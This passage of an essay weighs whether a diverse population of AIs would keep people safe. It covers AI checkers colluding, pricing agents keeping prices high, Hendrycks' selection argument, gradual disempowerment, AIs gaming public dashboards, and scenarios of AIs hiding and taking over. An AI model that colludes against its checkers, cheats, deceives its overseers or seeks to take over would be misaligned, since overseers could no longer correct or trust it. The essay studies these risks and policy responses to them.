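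With 128 copies, the collusion rate ranged from 13 to 93 per cent depending on the model. In groups of 16, the rule against sharing reduced collusion in 8 of the 14 models but did not prevent it. More capable models did not necessarily collude more, which is mild evidence against the view that collusion increases with intelligence. But these copies were trying to pass a quiz, and the sceptics' argument is about systems that can reason their way to a bargain when much more is at stake.

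Small tests again underestimated collusion in large groups. A model's behavior in pairs predicted its collusion rate in groups of up to 16 copies with a median error of 2 percentage points. With 64 or 128 copies, most models colluded more than predicted, because each copy could see what many others had written and followed their example. This mechanism differs from the one in Crawley and Tanaka's equation, but it also supports testing a population at the size people will use.

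Groups that mixed two models colluded less than the average for groups of either model alone. Different titles stood out to each model, so each model's copies converged on their own titles. This fits Drexler's claim about diversity, although copies of each model still grouped together.

Results from markets are less encouraging. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), AI agents set prices for competing sellers. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not stop them from keeping prices high. The larger model led and the smaller one followed, so the difference in ability may even have helped them collude by giving each a clear role. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also suggests that mixing models does not reliably disrupt price collusion.

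The two cases probably differ because sellers can watch one another. In the quiz, copies had to think of the same title, so it mattered that different models think differently. In a market, each seller sees the other's price and can respond next time, which lets two quite different systems learn to cooperate. Drexler warns against this kind of repeated, visible interaction in his conditions.

Differences in aims did disrupt price collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that agents colluded less when some gave more weight than others to future profits. To see why this might happen, suppose two sellers each earn 50 a week while both keep prices high. If one undercuts the other, it earns 90 that week, but the resulting price war leaves both with 30 a week from then on.

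| How much a seller values each week compared with the one before | Value of keeping prices high | Value of undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 360 |
| 50% | 100 | 120 |

The patient seller would keep prices high, but the impatient one undercuts and ends the arrangement. If the sellers met only once, both would undercut, since 90 is more than 50. A developer who wants AI checkers to resist collusion should therefore probably pay more attention to what each checker gains and how often they interact than to whether they come from different companies.

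*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) also recommends changing a group's membership. An operator could keep adding agents, retiring others and moving some between groups, so that no set of them is together long enough to settle into colluding. The paper favours mixing models from different developers, and cites a 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues in which more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion. The pricing experiments suggest this will work in some settings but not others.

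In Vaid's experiments, agents learned to cheat from their neighbours' work, so shuffling agents between groups to break up a cartel could also spread cheating. Replacing an agent with a fresh one that can't read its predecessor's notes would reduce that risk, but the new agent would also miss any useful experience in them.

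## Would people be safe in a balanced population of AIs?

People could lose out even if the checks work, meaning that no AI system outgrows the others, the checkers don't collude, and the balance of power among the systems lasts. A balance among powerful parties may not protect weaker ones. Between 1772 and 1795, for example, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves, partly so that none of them would gain too much on the others. The balance among the three powers survived, but Poland did not become an independent state again until 1918.

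A pond can also stay stable while losing a species. People in a balanced population of AIs might end up in Poland's position even if no AI set out to harm them.

### Only the survivors are visible

Nearly every complex system that has lasted long enough for us to notice has already settled into some kind of balance. We rarely see the systems that fell apart, or the members that the surviving systems lost along the way. This weakens the common argument that many AIs would balance one another because many agents with different aims coexist in forests and markets.

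Suppose someone puts ten species on each of 100 islands. All ten survive on 20 of the islands, but only four survive on each of the other 80. A visitor a century later finds 100 stable islands where the remaining species coexist, but only 520 of the original 1,000 populations are left. Judging by the survivors, the visitor would badly overestimate the chances of a species about to land on a new island. People in a world of new AIs would be closer to that species than to the survivors.

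Biologists know about the lost cichlids of Lake Victoria because the fish died out recently enough for people to record it. An introduced snake wiped out most of the forest birds of Guam, and biologists know about that loss for the same reason.

This objection removes one reason for optimism, but it doesn't show that new mixtures usually go badly. Finding that out would require following them from the start. Most introduced species do little damage. About half of new American businesses close within five years, and the economy survives. But the owners and staff of a failed business can find other work, whereas humanity has no other world to move to. People's safety therefore depends on the survival rate of a mixture's members, not just on whether the mixture as a whole survives.

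Human societies may be a less reassuring precedent for AIs than they seem. Cooperation has mostly benefited people, but they cooperate partly because nobody can do much alone. An AI that can copy itself and control many robots needs partners less, so its owner may see more to gain from attacking first.

### What competition selects

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives a more direct reason to expect people to do badly. The argument has five steps:

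1. There will be many different AIs, because companies, armies and individuals want them for different jobs.
2. New AIs will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, adapt and imitate whatever works.
3. Some kinds of AI will spread faster than others.
4. Natural selection will therefore favour whatever helps an AI to spread. That includes being useful, but also seeming more useful than it is, being hard to switch off, and gaining resources.
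5. Developers who remove the harmful traits will lose business to developers who don't.

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends this. A cuckoo that lays its egg in another bird's nest does not plan to exploit the other bird, but cuckoos that do this leave more offspring.

For example, one company might tell its AI agents never to break the law, while another tells them not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options, so they should do slightly better. Whether they spread depends on how often customers catch and drop them. Suppose they start as 1 per cent of all agents, and their numbers grow 5 per cent a month faster than those of the honest agents. If customers never drop them, they make up half of all agents after about eight years. If customers drop 3 per cent of them each month, this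 takes about 21 years. If customers drop 5 per cent, the dishonest agents slowly die out.

Hendrycks agrees with the ecological argument that variety makes a population more resilient. But here the population is the AIs, so variety will help them adapt and spread as a group, and will presumably make them harder for people to remove. Some optimists hope that AIs would keep people involved in decisions for the sake of variety. Hendrycks replies that this would stop making sense once AIs were better at everything, just as adding toddlers would not improve a jury of adults.

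The usual causes of cooperation in nature might not help people either. Animals often help partners that repay them, but in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Hendrycks on Why Evolution Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks compares an AI dealing with people to someone waiting for a sloth to process their paperwork. An AI would gain little from working with partners that slow. Animals also help their relatives, and a similar tendency in AIs might lead them to favour other AIs.

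#### Who does the selecting?

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that people still decide which AIs to copy and which to discard. Dog breeders have produced many meek and obedient breeds by not letting aggressive dogs reproduce. Competition among breeders does not make the dogs selfish, because breeders produce the kind of dog that people want. Technology companies also borrow so many ideas from one another that AIs do not form the separate lines of descent on which natural selection works best.

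The paper's best example is aviation. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they consider dangerous. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

Aviation is a favourable case, though, because the passengers are the customers, they suffer if the plane crashes, and everyone hears about it. An AI may harm someone other than its customer, or harm the customer in a way the customer enjoys. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that selection for usefulness makes AIs submissive and sycophantic, with no drive to dominate, and that the danger is in AIs confirming people's unrealistic beliefs. This is much milder than a takeover, but it shows that customers can select for something bad for them.

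Customers can also select for traits that are bad for other people. Hendrycks points out on the podcast that much of today's deliberate selection favours AIs that can replace human workers. An employer that buys such an AI gets what it wanted, and the AI remains tame.

#### Farms and ecosystems

Boudry and Friederich concede that AIs would be dangerous if they "went feral", meaning that they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power. They also warn that domesticated AIs are not necessarily safe, because an army might breed them to kill.

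Researchers disagree about how close AIs are to going feral. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without human control. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry accepts the distinction but thinks the ecosystem scenario is further off than they suggest. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the three invoke the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no reason to delay affordable measures against serious or irreversible harm. Rana and Singh, in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), add that regulators can't use the distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

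All of them treat the ecosystem as the dangerous case. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also warns that people may lose control of "an ecosystem of competing AIs" in the long run. A varied population of AIs would therefore probably be safer if it resembled a mixed farm rather than a pond, with people controlling which kinds multiply.

### Institutions that no longer need people

People could also lose their influence even if every AI does what its owner asks. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting a company. The less obvious reason is that these institutions can't function without people.

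In the United States, workers' pay amounts to about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending to about 70 per cent. Companies pay people because they need workers, and they make what people want because those workers have money to spend. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. If AI replaces all these people, companies and governments could carry on, but they would have much less reason to look after people.

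Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment. Suppose people spend 100 units a year and AI-run companies spend 10 on their own operations. People's spending grows by 3 per cent a year and the companies' by 25 per cent.

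| | Today | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by people | 100 | 181 |
| Spending by AI-run companies | 10 | 867 |
| People's share | 91% | 17% |

People can buy 81 per cent more of anything whose price has not changed, but the amount of land is fixed. If everyone spends the same fraction of their budget on land, people end up with 17 per cent of it, less than a fifth of what they had. Food and housing could become unaffordable while most other things were cheaper than ever.

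#### Do institutions check one another?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence institutions have on one another can work against people as easily as it can protect them. Governments regulate markets, and public opinion influences governments, but for decades the tobacco industry used its money to shape both laws and public attitudes.

Using one institution to correct another can also move the problem from the first to the second. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the government instead of employers, but the government no longer depends on them. In the ecological argument's terms, this would be a correlated failure, because the economy, the government and the culture would all stop serving people for the same reason. None of them would depend on people any more, so a balance among them would not protect people.

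The best historical evidence comes from states that depend on oil revenue. Their rulers rely less on taxpayers and often give citizens less say. But Norway was already a well-established democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Pensioners are also an encouraging case, since they do little paid work yet receive a large share of public spending in many democracies. However, the soldiers, police and most of the taxpayers in those countries are still human. Both cases suggest that institutions can keep serving people they don't need, at least if people set them up well in advance, but neither shows what would happen if institutions needed almost nobody.

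#### Would votes be enough?

Arbel and colleagues argue that people would keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Someone has to receive the returns from automation, so governments could tax those returns and support the people who lost their jobs. But *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that people could keep their votes and formal authority after losing real power. Human officials get less practice at making judgements each time their institution bypasses them, until nobody has the expertise to challenge an AI's decision.

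The first signs of danger may appear while people still seem to be in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will compete against teams of people and AI before they compete against AIs alone. If those teams are more efficient than people working alone but their work reflects human values less well, important work could gradually move away from what people want, even though a person approves all of it.

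*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds important mechanisms missing from the gradual disempowerment scenario by Kulveit and colleagues. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people delegate decisions all the time while keeping ways to change the rules, so dependence on machines is not enough to establish disempowerment. Under its definition, people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it.

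By that definition, a city that lets AI run its water supply has not lost control if its engineers can still run the pumps by hand and the council can order them to. If the engineers have retired and nobody has trained replacements, the council's authority is mostly a formality. In ecological terms, trained engineers are a buffer, and like other buffers, they can run out without anyone noticing.

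#### If developers race

All this could happen quickly if developers race. They would give AIs more and more power, then send them to acquire more. They would remove people from decisions because checking takes time, even when they did not fully understand or trust the AIs. AIs would design new AIs and new machines, many specialised for particular places and tasks. The result could be an ecosystem of artificial life that extends far beyond data centres, with nobody in overall control. Testing each AI separately might reveal little about this ecosystem, just as examining individual traders reveals little about a financial crash.

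Some people think the only hope in such a world is collective security, an order that protects the interests of every kind of member so that they all have a stake in preserving it. An AI that is strong today might support this order because it could be weak tomorrow. This is a good reason for AIs to protect other AIs, but a weaker reason to protect people. AIs could agree on rules that protect every AI but leave people out, much as human rights protect every human but not pigs.

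### Punishing defectors

Audrey Tang's local AIs, each of which serves one community, are meant to avoid this kind of race. Sceptics argue that they would fail unless something with power over them could punish defectors. An AI that uses resources to support people has less left for competition, so the AIs that use less on people gradually win. A simple rule that every large AI must support 100,000 people would not solve this, because the most competitive AIs would find the way to pass the inspection that used the fewest resources.

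How quickly the defectors win depends on how much it costs to look after people. Suppose an AI that reinvests all its income grows by 20 per cent in each period, and one that spends part of its income on people grows by proportionately less. The defectors spend nothing on people and start with 1 per cent of all resources. The table shows how long they take to reach half of all resources.

| Share of income that the other AIs spend on people | If a period is a year | If a period is a week |
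|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 2,750 years | about 53 years |
| 10% | about 270 years | about 5 years |
| 50% | about 53 years | about 1 year |

The defectors win in every case, as the sceptics say. But if looking after people takes few resources and growth is not too fast, there is plenty of time to stop them.

However, the other AIs might not want to fight a defector. They could copy it instead, which takes fewer resources and preserves the balance of power just as well. The AIs would then still keep one another in check, but none of them would look after people.

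Tang accepts that a defector nobody could punish would eventually win, and proposes building up enforcement in stages. Communities would first learn to control the AI they already have, such as the algorithms that recommend videos. They would establish rules in areas where defence is easier than attack, and the largest players would then enforce those rules where attack is easier. Better-coordinated communities could later build AIs that care only about their own community and that nobody can manipulate. If nobody could take the next step safely, the communities would be organised enough to stop.

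Tang cites as a precedent the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out Freon and similar gases because they damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed on deadlines before affordable substitutes were available on a large scale, and this pushed companies to develop them. Tang thinks AIs that people can steer and that stay within limits could become the norm in a similar way, because most businesses also want them.

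The sceptics think AIs without such limits would earn far more, whereas giving up Freon cost companies relatively little. Enforcement would also be harder. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that someone was producing one of the banned gases again, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. A developer that quietly loosened the limits on its AI would leave no such physical trace, and the sceptics expect the change to be much easier to hide than to detect.

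Tang also suggests public dashboards that show what communities want and whether AI is, for instance, increasing polarisation. The sceptics agree that these would help for a while, but a sufficiently capable AI could learn to keep the figures looking good while people's lives got worse.

Both sides want an enforcer that can stop the worst behaviour while leaving room for variety among the AIs under it. They disagree about whether people can build one in time. Having one would depart from the pond analogy, since a pond has no enforcer.

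### Cooperation, avoidance or indifference

Some people are more hopeful because, in nature, strong species rarely set out to destroy weak ones. More often, one of three things happens:

- *Mutualism.* Both sides benefit. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking their young, apparently because the wolves find it easier to catch rodents there.
- *Avoidance.* Conflict costs more than it is worth. People could kill far more jellyfish than they do, but it is easier to swim somewhere else.
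- *Indifference.* The strong species pays no attention to the weak one, as with people and most plankton.

On this view, there is no particular reason to expect AIs to be different. Greater ability makes it easier to destroy people, but also easier to avoid them or work with them. People might happily hire ants to inspect narrow pipes if they could talk to each other. An AI could talk to people, so it might find many such bargains.

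Counting species is misleading because people want nothing from most of the ones they ignore. When people wanted land, they cleared forests and wiped out many of the animals living there, without hostility towards them. An indifferent AI that wanted land or electricity could do the same to people.

Having many AIs also makes it harder to keep people safe, because all of them would have to leave people alone. If one AI threatened both people and other AIs, the others might stop it, but they might not if it threatened only people.

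Mutualism is more promising, but it lasts only as long as the weaker partner is hard to replace. Farmers look after bees because nothing else pollinates their crops as cheaply. Americans had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, when they needed them for transport and farm work, but only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and lorries had replaced them.

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes how a partnership between people and AIs could become more permanent. Suppose each child received a copy of its parents' AI. An AI that helped its family have more children would also spread copies of itself, so natural selection would favour AIs that were good partners. But this works only while AIs spread mainly through families. An AI that could copy itself onto a rented server would not need to help a family in order to spread.

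### When could property and trade survive?

People might not have to be useful to be safe if they owned things that AIs wanted. Property could protect them only in a world with several powers, because under a singleton people would own only what the ruling AI let them keep. This protection therefore depends partly on whether one AI can become far more powerful than the others.

Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its rivals, and its AI starts to improve itself. If its ability doubles every three months, it will be four times as capable as its rivals' AIs when they reach the same starting point. If its ability doubles every week, it will be about 67 million times as capable. Training a new model has typically taken months, and each further improvement may be harder than the last, so many AIs of roughly similar strength seem more likely than one AI suddenly dominating the rest. But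 that could change if AIs find ways to improve without lengthy retraining.

The strongest AI may still be weaker than all the others together, and they have a reason to unite against it, as states and players of strategy games often do when one side gets too strong. A world with many AIs also gives people more than one chance. If the first very capable AI turns out to be misaligned, the others might contain it, as a mostly law-abiding society contains its criminals, and developers could learn from the mistake. This works only if defence is about as easy as attack and enough of the other AIs are on people's side.

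Competition might produce some decency in AIs. Human kindness and fairness probably evolved because groups that cooperated did better, and AIs might develop similar habits for similar reasons. But they could be fair to one another without being fair to people. Companies keep contracts with other companies that have something to offer or could sue, and AIs could likewise go on dealing fairly with one another in a world with no people left.

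The table lists what people could still offer or enforce in a world of many AIs, and what would bring it to an end.

| What people have | Why it protects them | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | AIs pay for work that people do more cheaply | Machines that do it for less than people can live on |
| Land, computers and shares | AIs must pay rent or dividends | Courts and police that no longer answer to people |
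| Votes | Governments make laws for AIs | Officials who can't understand or enforce those laws |
| Control of electricity and chip factories | People can threaten to stop supplies | AIs that run these themselves |
| AIs that care about people | They protect people without payment | Later AIs that don't inherit the concern |

Labour is probably the weakest of these. Trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything, because the stronger side gains by concentrating on what it does best and leaving the rest to the other. But if an AI can do a job for a dollar an hour, nobody will pay a person much more than that for the same work, and a dollar an hour may not buy enough food. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do everything. A long period of rising wages would not show that workers were safe.

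Ownership is better, because shareholders can live on dividends without working. But it protects only people who own something, and someone has to enforce it. A five-year-old can inherit a house and keep it because adults run the courts and want the law to protect their own children. If AIs ran the courts, people would have to rely on them much as the child relies on adults. Votes also depend on someone to enforce them. Control of electricity gives people power only as long as they are willing to cut it off and can live without the AIs that would shut down.

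AIs that care about people would not need to be paid or threatened to keep them safe. They would not have to care very much, because an economy a hundred times as large as today's could give everyone the current average income for 1 per cent of its output. If AIs with a third of all power insisted on this, the indifferent ones would have little to gain from a war over such a small share. But developers would first have to make a large share of powerful AIs care about people, and those AIs would have to make the AIs they build care too.

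## Should AI be spread among many developers or held by a few?

The pond analogy often comes up in arguments about who should control the most capable AI. As of December 2026, a few companies control it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest models the public can use, and the leading companies have stronger ones they have not released. The best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind.

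In *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance*, Jang notes that computing power also remains concentrated, so a singleton is still possible. A handful of American technology companies own much of it. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the machines that print their finest circuits.

Use of AI is much more widely spread. More than a billion people use it, mostly through companies that can watch for abuse and cut customers off. Nobody can cut off a person who has downloaded an open-weight model. A *holder* is anyone who can run a model without anyone else's permission. The strongest models have very few holders, while slightly weaker ones have a great many.

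If the gap stays the same, anyone with enough computers will be able to do in some months what only a few companies can do today. Restricting the strongest models would then give defenders time to prepare, but would not permanently stop dangerous abilities from spreading.

### The case for spreading AI

The technologist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam comes from Egypt and grew up hearing family stories about how its dictatorship lied to people. In *Two AI futures to choose from*, he argues that concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. He therefore puts the burden of proof on those who want AI to be held by a few.

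In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, an interview from November 2026, Naam says he thinks broad access is the best way to help defenders secure their own systems. Suppose a bank and a thief use the same model to look for weaknesses in the bank's software. If the bank looks first and repairs what it finds, the thief's copy will find little else, because the two copies share blind spots. Shared blind spots are a weakness among checkers, but here they help the defender. Defenders still have to search as hard as attackers and repair flaws before attackers can exploit them, which a small clinic with old software may be unable to do.

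Second, he argues that competition can prevent a monopoly. Customers can switch between language models more easily than between operating systems, so a leading company can't lock them in. He considers several rival companies with closed models much safer than one, and thinks open-weight models reduce the risk further. The argument is plausible for models, but the rivals still depend on the same few chip suppliers.

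Naam would also like people to use their AIs to check other people's AIs. Today's models make many of the same mistakes, so this would work less well than you might expect from how many models there are, but outsiders can't check a model at all without access to it. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that the public often finds faults in a new model that the developer's own testers missed. A single organisation would probably put less effort into attacking its own systems than many users and rivals do together.

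Naam replies to concerns about misuse that every technology has caused damage, and that the proposed remedies could lead to totalitarianism. He says he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, has similar priorities, and fears people who use AI to oppress and kill other people more than AI that kills everyone.

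#### Tyrants and first strikes

A single project might start out in good hands and not stay there. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that ultimate power attracts intense competition for the top job, and that ruthless people tend to win it. If the project gets a new leader every ten years, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being a tyrant, the chance of at least one tyrant within a century is 65 per cent. The first tyrant might then use the AI to prevent anyone from replacing them.

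Getting to a single project could also be dangerous. Several rival states have nuclear weapons, and if one believed another was about to gain permanent control of the world through AI, it might attack first. A plan for a single project therefore has to give the other powers a reason to accept it, perhaps by sharing control with them.

Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* argues that a singleton is unlikely to last, because factions within a state or a mind cooperate mainly against outside resistance. A singleton would face none, so it would eventually split and fight itself. This is some reason not to rely on permanent central control, but the eventual split would do little to help people who live under the singleton before it or through the war afterwards.

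A different argument for dispersal starts from the view that AI is less exceptional than both sides assume. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare it to electricity and the internet, and reject treating it as a separate species. They would rather make society more resilient to misuse, which in ecological terms means building buffers, than restrict who has AI.

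### The case for few hands

Nuclear bombs need material that is very hard to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb could have been made from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city even at great cost to themselves, so no threat of punishment would deter them.

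If one person in a million is like this, about 1,000 such people will be among the users of a technology that a billion people can use. If only 5,000 carefully guarded employees can use it, the chance that at least one of them is such a person is about 0.5 per cent, and screening could lower it further.

But modest restrictions may achieve little. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future disaster would take. It might take a thousand people with a weak weapon or one person with a very strong one. If the number could lie anywhere across three to six powers of ten, with each power equally likely, halving the number of attackers covers only 0.3 of a power of ten, or 5 to 10 per cent of the range. Halving the number of people with access would have the same effect,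 while reducing it from a billion to a thousand, a drop of six powers of ten, would cover the whole range.

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger is that very capable AI gives people power and makes dangerous technologies easier to create, whether or not the AI ever escapes control. A model that taught a small group to make a deadly virus would not threaten extinction "by itself", so Naam's condition for changing his mind might not be met until it was too late. A reader of *Two AI futures to choose from* similarly objected that a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons would not make anyone safer.

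The economist Robin Hanson is less worried. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he doubts that mass destruction is becoming cheap, and warns against relying too much on governance. The record so far is mixed. Cheap drones and published genetic sequences have given people outside government new abilities, yet only nine states have nuclear weapons after eighty years. That is probably in large part because fissile material is hard to make, whereas AI models are easy to copy.

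#### Rivals who fear one another

Even AI holders who would rather live in peace could be dangerous. In *If we solve alignment do we die anyway*, a 2024 forum post, Seth Herd assumes that developers succeed in building AIs that follow orders. If many people then have AIs that can improve themselves, someone may eventually tell one to hide, grow stronger and take over. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each player does better by attacking, though all would prefer that nobody did, and the losers get no second round in which to punish the winner.

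Suppose peace is worth 60 to each holder, victory 100 and defeat 0. A surprise attack succeeds half the time, so attacking is worth 50 on average. Waiting is worth 60 if nobody else attacks and 0 if somebody does, so waiting is better only if the chance of being attacked is below one in six. If each rival has a 2 per cent chance of attacking, a holder with nine rivals should wait, but a holder with ten should attack. The rivals are making the same calculation, so their chance of attacking would soon rise above 2 per cent too.

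Herd concludes that the world might survive a handful of governments having such AIs, though not indefinitely. Herd hopes the first governments to have them will agree to stop others from building more, and will share the benefits widely so that other governments accept this.

Readers of the post questioned its assumption that whoever attacks first wins. One thought that only biotechnology came close to favouring attackers this strongly. Another pointed out that everyone else would have a reason to unite against an aggressor. If such an alliance cut the chance of a successful attack from a half to a fifth, a holder with 50 rivals would still do better to wait.

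Having few holders doesn't remove this problem. The nuclear arms race had only two main rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, yet the world had 70,000 nuclear warheads by 1986. Bostrom reports that strategists credit the relative stability after the mid-1960s to weapons that could survive a first strike, especially missiles on submarines. These weapons worked as a buffer because a state that could absorb an attack and still respond had less reason to panic. Holders of powerful AI might similarly be safer with backup computers that no rival could disable in a single attack.

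#### Pausing together

If AI starts to look too dangerous, a few developers can stop more easily than many. Suppose each developer has a 95 per cent chance of agreeing to a pause and keeping to it. The chance that all of them do so is 77 per cent with five developers and about 0.6 per cent with a hundred. Franzen reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for AI companies and countries to pace the most advanced development together.

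Even a small group can't pause for long if others catch up. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise China could steal a very capable system while it was rapidly improving. The companies then could not slow down without falling behind, even if their own models began to misbehave. An open-weight developer a few months behind would put similar pressure on them even without a theft.

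The two sides also worry about different irreversible mistakes. Supporters of concentration argue that a government can later relax limits on access, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Supporters of dispersal reply that a tyrant with the only powerful AI would not relax those limits.

### When do more holders make people safer?

Suppose each holder of a very capable AI has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe with it, by malice or accident. If the holders are independent and nobody can stop them, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.99^*n* for *n* holders.

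But each new holder is also a possible defender. Suppose each of the others has an independent 20 per cent chance of stopping an attack, for example by spotting it early or having already repaired the weakness. An attack then gets past all of them with probability 0.8^(*n* − 1). In the last column of the table, one attack in ten is of a kind that nobody can stop.

| Holders | Nobody can stop an attack | Each other holder may stop it | The same, but one attack in ten is unstoppable |
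|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 63.4% | practically 0% | 9.5% |

In the third column, five holders are more dangerous than one, but twenty are much safer than either. Going from one holder to a few adds attackers without adding enough defenders to make much difference. If the real world resembled this column, choosing a few holders as a compromise between one and many could be the worst option.

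The last column shows how much depends on the attacks that nobody can stop. With 100 holders, these attacks account for nearly all the remaining risk. To keep the risk as low as it is with a single holder, 100 holders would have to stop about 99 attacks in 100, and 1,000 holders about 999 in 1,000.

How quickly people can defend themselves depends on the kind of attack. They can often repair software within days, and one repair can protect millions of computers. But even a very fast vaccine programme takes months to reach most people, while a contagious virus may double its cases every few days. Giving everyone the same AI might therefore make computer networks safer and pandemics more likely. A developer could respond by publishing a model that is good at finding software faults but limited in virology, if the developer could separate the two abilities in a way that users couldn't reverse.

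The result also depends on the assumption that each holder has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. If fear of rivals doubled that chance, five undefended holders would bring the yearly risk to 9.6 per cent instead of 4.9. If a sole holder were five times as likely to abuse its power because nobody could resist it, the yearly risk would be 5 per cent, slightly higher than with five undefended holders at 1 per cent each. Naam and Bostrom could agree on the mathematics and still disagree about which adjustment is larger. Even with a single holder at 1 per cent a year, the risk over a decade is 9.6 per cent.

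### Few holders and many users

Many people can use a technology without holding it. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored providers make DNA to order, instead of letting the public buy synthesis machines. Many synthesis companies already screen their orders voluntarily. The leading AI companies similarly sell access to models that stay on their own computers, so they can refuse a request, investigate a customer or withdraw a faulty model.

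This arrangement provides negative feedback, because customers who abuse the model lose access. It keeps some of the benefits of dispersal, since a bank can use the model to find its own weaknesses but can't remove the model's safeguards. But providers can see what their customers do and decide who may use the model. A provider might turn away a security researcher whose tests look like attacks, or cut off a political opponent of its government. The arrangement also stops working once someone steals the model or publishes an equally capable one.

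Choosing between many developers and a few doesn't settle how users' AI agents will treat one another. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats that get a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and ten carry on and come home with fish. If a tenth of the captains who still obey the warnings stop doing so after each trip, more than half the boats will be ignoring them after six more trips.

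AI agents could face the same choice without a harbourmaster, fines or reputations. Bariach and Law use the term *unruly swarms* for populations of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that nobody can predict, even if each agent is aligned. They still consider it essential to train safe agents, but they want equal investment in the conditions and incentives of the agents' shared environment, so that it can absorb some bad actors.

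If a harbourmaster detects one offender in four, a fine of more than four times the value of the catch makes it unprofitable to ignore warnings. This works whatever the captains' characters, and it keeps the ninety from being tempted to copy the ten. Even small temptations matter. Bostrom guesses that half of people would do something slightly harmful for a gain of less than 1 per cent of their income, even if the combined effect was disastrous.

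In fishing, such rules have worked fairly well in some coastal waters, where one government can inspect the boats, but much less well on the high seas. They may be even harder to enforce on AI agents, which can move between countries faster than any boat.

### Limits and circuit breakers for agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) give a more detailed plan for such an environment in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They think general intelligence may first appear in a network of specialised agents, none of which has it alone. A company might use one agent to find financial filings, another to extract the figures and a third to analyse them, producing a report that no single agent could have written. If a network acquired dangerous abilities in this way, tests of individual agents might miss them.

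They would have agents trade with one another inside a controlled market. The table sets out six of their measures.

| Measure | What it imitates in ecology | Main cost | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate markets with guarded gateways | Compartments | Slower, less useful agents | Inside companies and single computers |
| Small fees on each interaction | Crowding, which slows growth | Honest agents pay too | Share trading |
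| Circuit breakers | Negative feedback | False alarms stop useful work | Stock exchanges |
| Deposits that offenders lose | Predators that gain from prey, if the victim is paid | Small operators may be unable to afford them | Some blockchains |
| Insurance | A buffer | Premiums, and a fund that can run out | Cyberattacks on companies |
| Limits on any group's share of computing power | A predator that stops one species taking all the space | May hold back the most useful agents | Competition law, for companies |

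Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of these measures still need development, and nobody has tried the combination on a large population of capable agents. The evidence from other fields is a rough guide to what might go wrong.

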